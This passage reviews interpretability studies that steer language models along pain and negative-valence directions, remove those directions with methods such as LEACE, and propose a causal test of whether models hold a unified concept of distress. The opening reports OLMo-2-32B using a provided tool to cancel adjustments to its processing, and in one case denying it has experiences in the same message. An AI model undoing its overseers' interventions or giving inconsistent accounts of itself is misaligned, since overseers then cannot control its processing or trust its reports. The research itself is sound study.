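Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled any "adjustment" to its processing, without telling it what the adjustment did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering and about 21% at half that strength, compared with about 7% under random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. It didn't reliably choose to give itself the positive state. In one conversation, it cancelled the negative steering and denied having personal experiences in the same message.

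The pain direction had no such effect in the same set-up. Tagliabue and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32B used the tool on 2% to 5% of turns when steered along the pain direction and 7% to 9% when steered along random directions. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B never used the tool in about 2,800 turns of pain steering, even though some of Llama's replies described a crushing force that threatened to consume it.

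If both directions activated one concept of distress, and that concept led models to escape, the pain direction should have had at least some of the same effect. It didn't, and the way the researchers built the two directions may explain why. They made the pain direction by subtracting frightening and annoying sentences from painful ones, which removes much of what unpleasant states have in common. That common part may be what makes a model use the tool. Subtracting neutral sentences instead would keep it, and testing the resulting direction with the same tool would take little effort and show whether this explanation is right.

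The valence study can't show which unpleasant state matters. Its negative passages are split equally among distress, frustration, weariness and dread, and the researchers acknowledge treating valence as unitary. Their "distress" also appears narrow, with examples about an overflowing inbox and too many pots on the stove. Because the vector runs from unpleasant to pleasant passages, negative steering removes contentment as well as adding distress. Separate vectors for the four negative states, each measured relative to neutral text, would show whether the model cancels all of them or only one or two.

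### Removing a concept

Earlier language research also included experiments that remove a concept. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that probes find and measured the damage, a method they called "amnesic probing". Removing many directions one after another can damage unrelated information, so later methods tried to change the activations as little as possible.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in one step. It uses the fact that no linear probe can do better than guessing if the average activation is the same for texts with the concept and texts without it. For two groups, it changes each activation as follows:

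h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. The fraction measures how far a text's activations lie towards one group, and the formula moves them back by that amount along the line between the averages, so both groups end up with the average μ. A nonlinear probe or the rest of the model may still detect the concept.

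Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether models need the pain direction by removing it. In their main version, they altered the weights so that no layer could write anything along it. In another, loosely based on LEACE, they removed several dimensions that covered the pain directions from a range of layers. They then gave the altered models 100 hostile conversations from the five categories that had scored highest for pain.

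The replies were essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. Only the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B differed, sometimes responding to hostility as if it were a joke. When told that it thought and felt nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" It responded this way in 17 of 100 conversations after the pain direction derived from the freely worded sentences was removed, and in 26 after both pain directions were removed. It never did so when unaltered, or after the removal of fear, negative emotion or a random direction. The pain directions therefore seem to help this one small model respond seriously to insults.

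The other 24 results are hard to interpret. As the researchers note, unaltered models mostly agreed with the hostile user or said that an AI has no feelings, so there was little distressed behaviour for the removal to reduce. The researchers confirmed that the activations no longer varied along the removed direction, but the models might have stored the same information elsewhere, as in the small models where Jiang could train a new probe after removing the first one's direction.

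### A causal test of unity

Researchers could test directly whether a model has a unified concept of distress by removing the direction for one kind of distress and measuring the effect on other kinds. The closest existing result concerns harm. Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights chosen for one kind of harmful answer also reduced other kinds. The distress test needs a behaviour that models already show, such as completing sentences. Models tend to continue a sentence about an injury with "Pain", and presumably continue one about a funeral with a word like "grief". If removing a direction built only from injuries also made the words for grief and shame less likely, the model would be using something that the three have in common.

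The loss might be small even if the shared component is real. Suppose the direction for each kind has length 1, and any two have a cosine of 0.25 because they share a common part. Three-quarters of the burn direction's squared length is then specific to burns, so removing that direction takes away only 25% of the common signal in a text about a funeral. Averaging the directions for burns, humiliation, guilt and failure dilutes their specific parts, so removing the average takes away 57% of that signal, even though the average was built without any funeral texts.

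The same removal should leave completions about anger and fear mostly intact. If it made those worse too, the common part would probably represent unpleasantness. Removing random directions and testing the model on ordinary questions would show how much of the loss came from general damage. Training new probes afterwards would show whether another copy of the common part remained. The test should also cover more than one behaviour, such as choosing between buttons or using the reset tool, because the words for grief could depend on a component that does not affect the model's actions.
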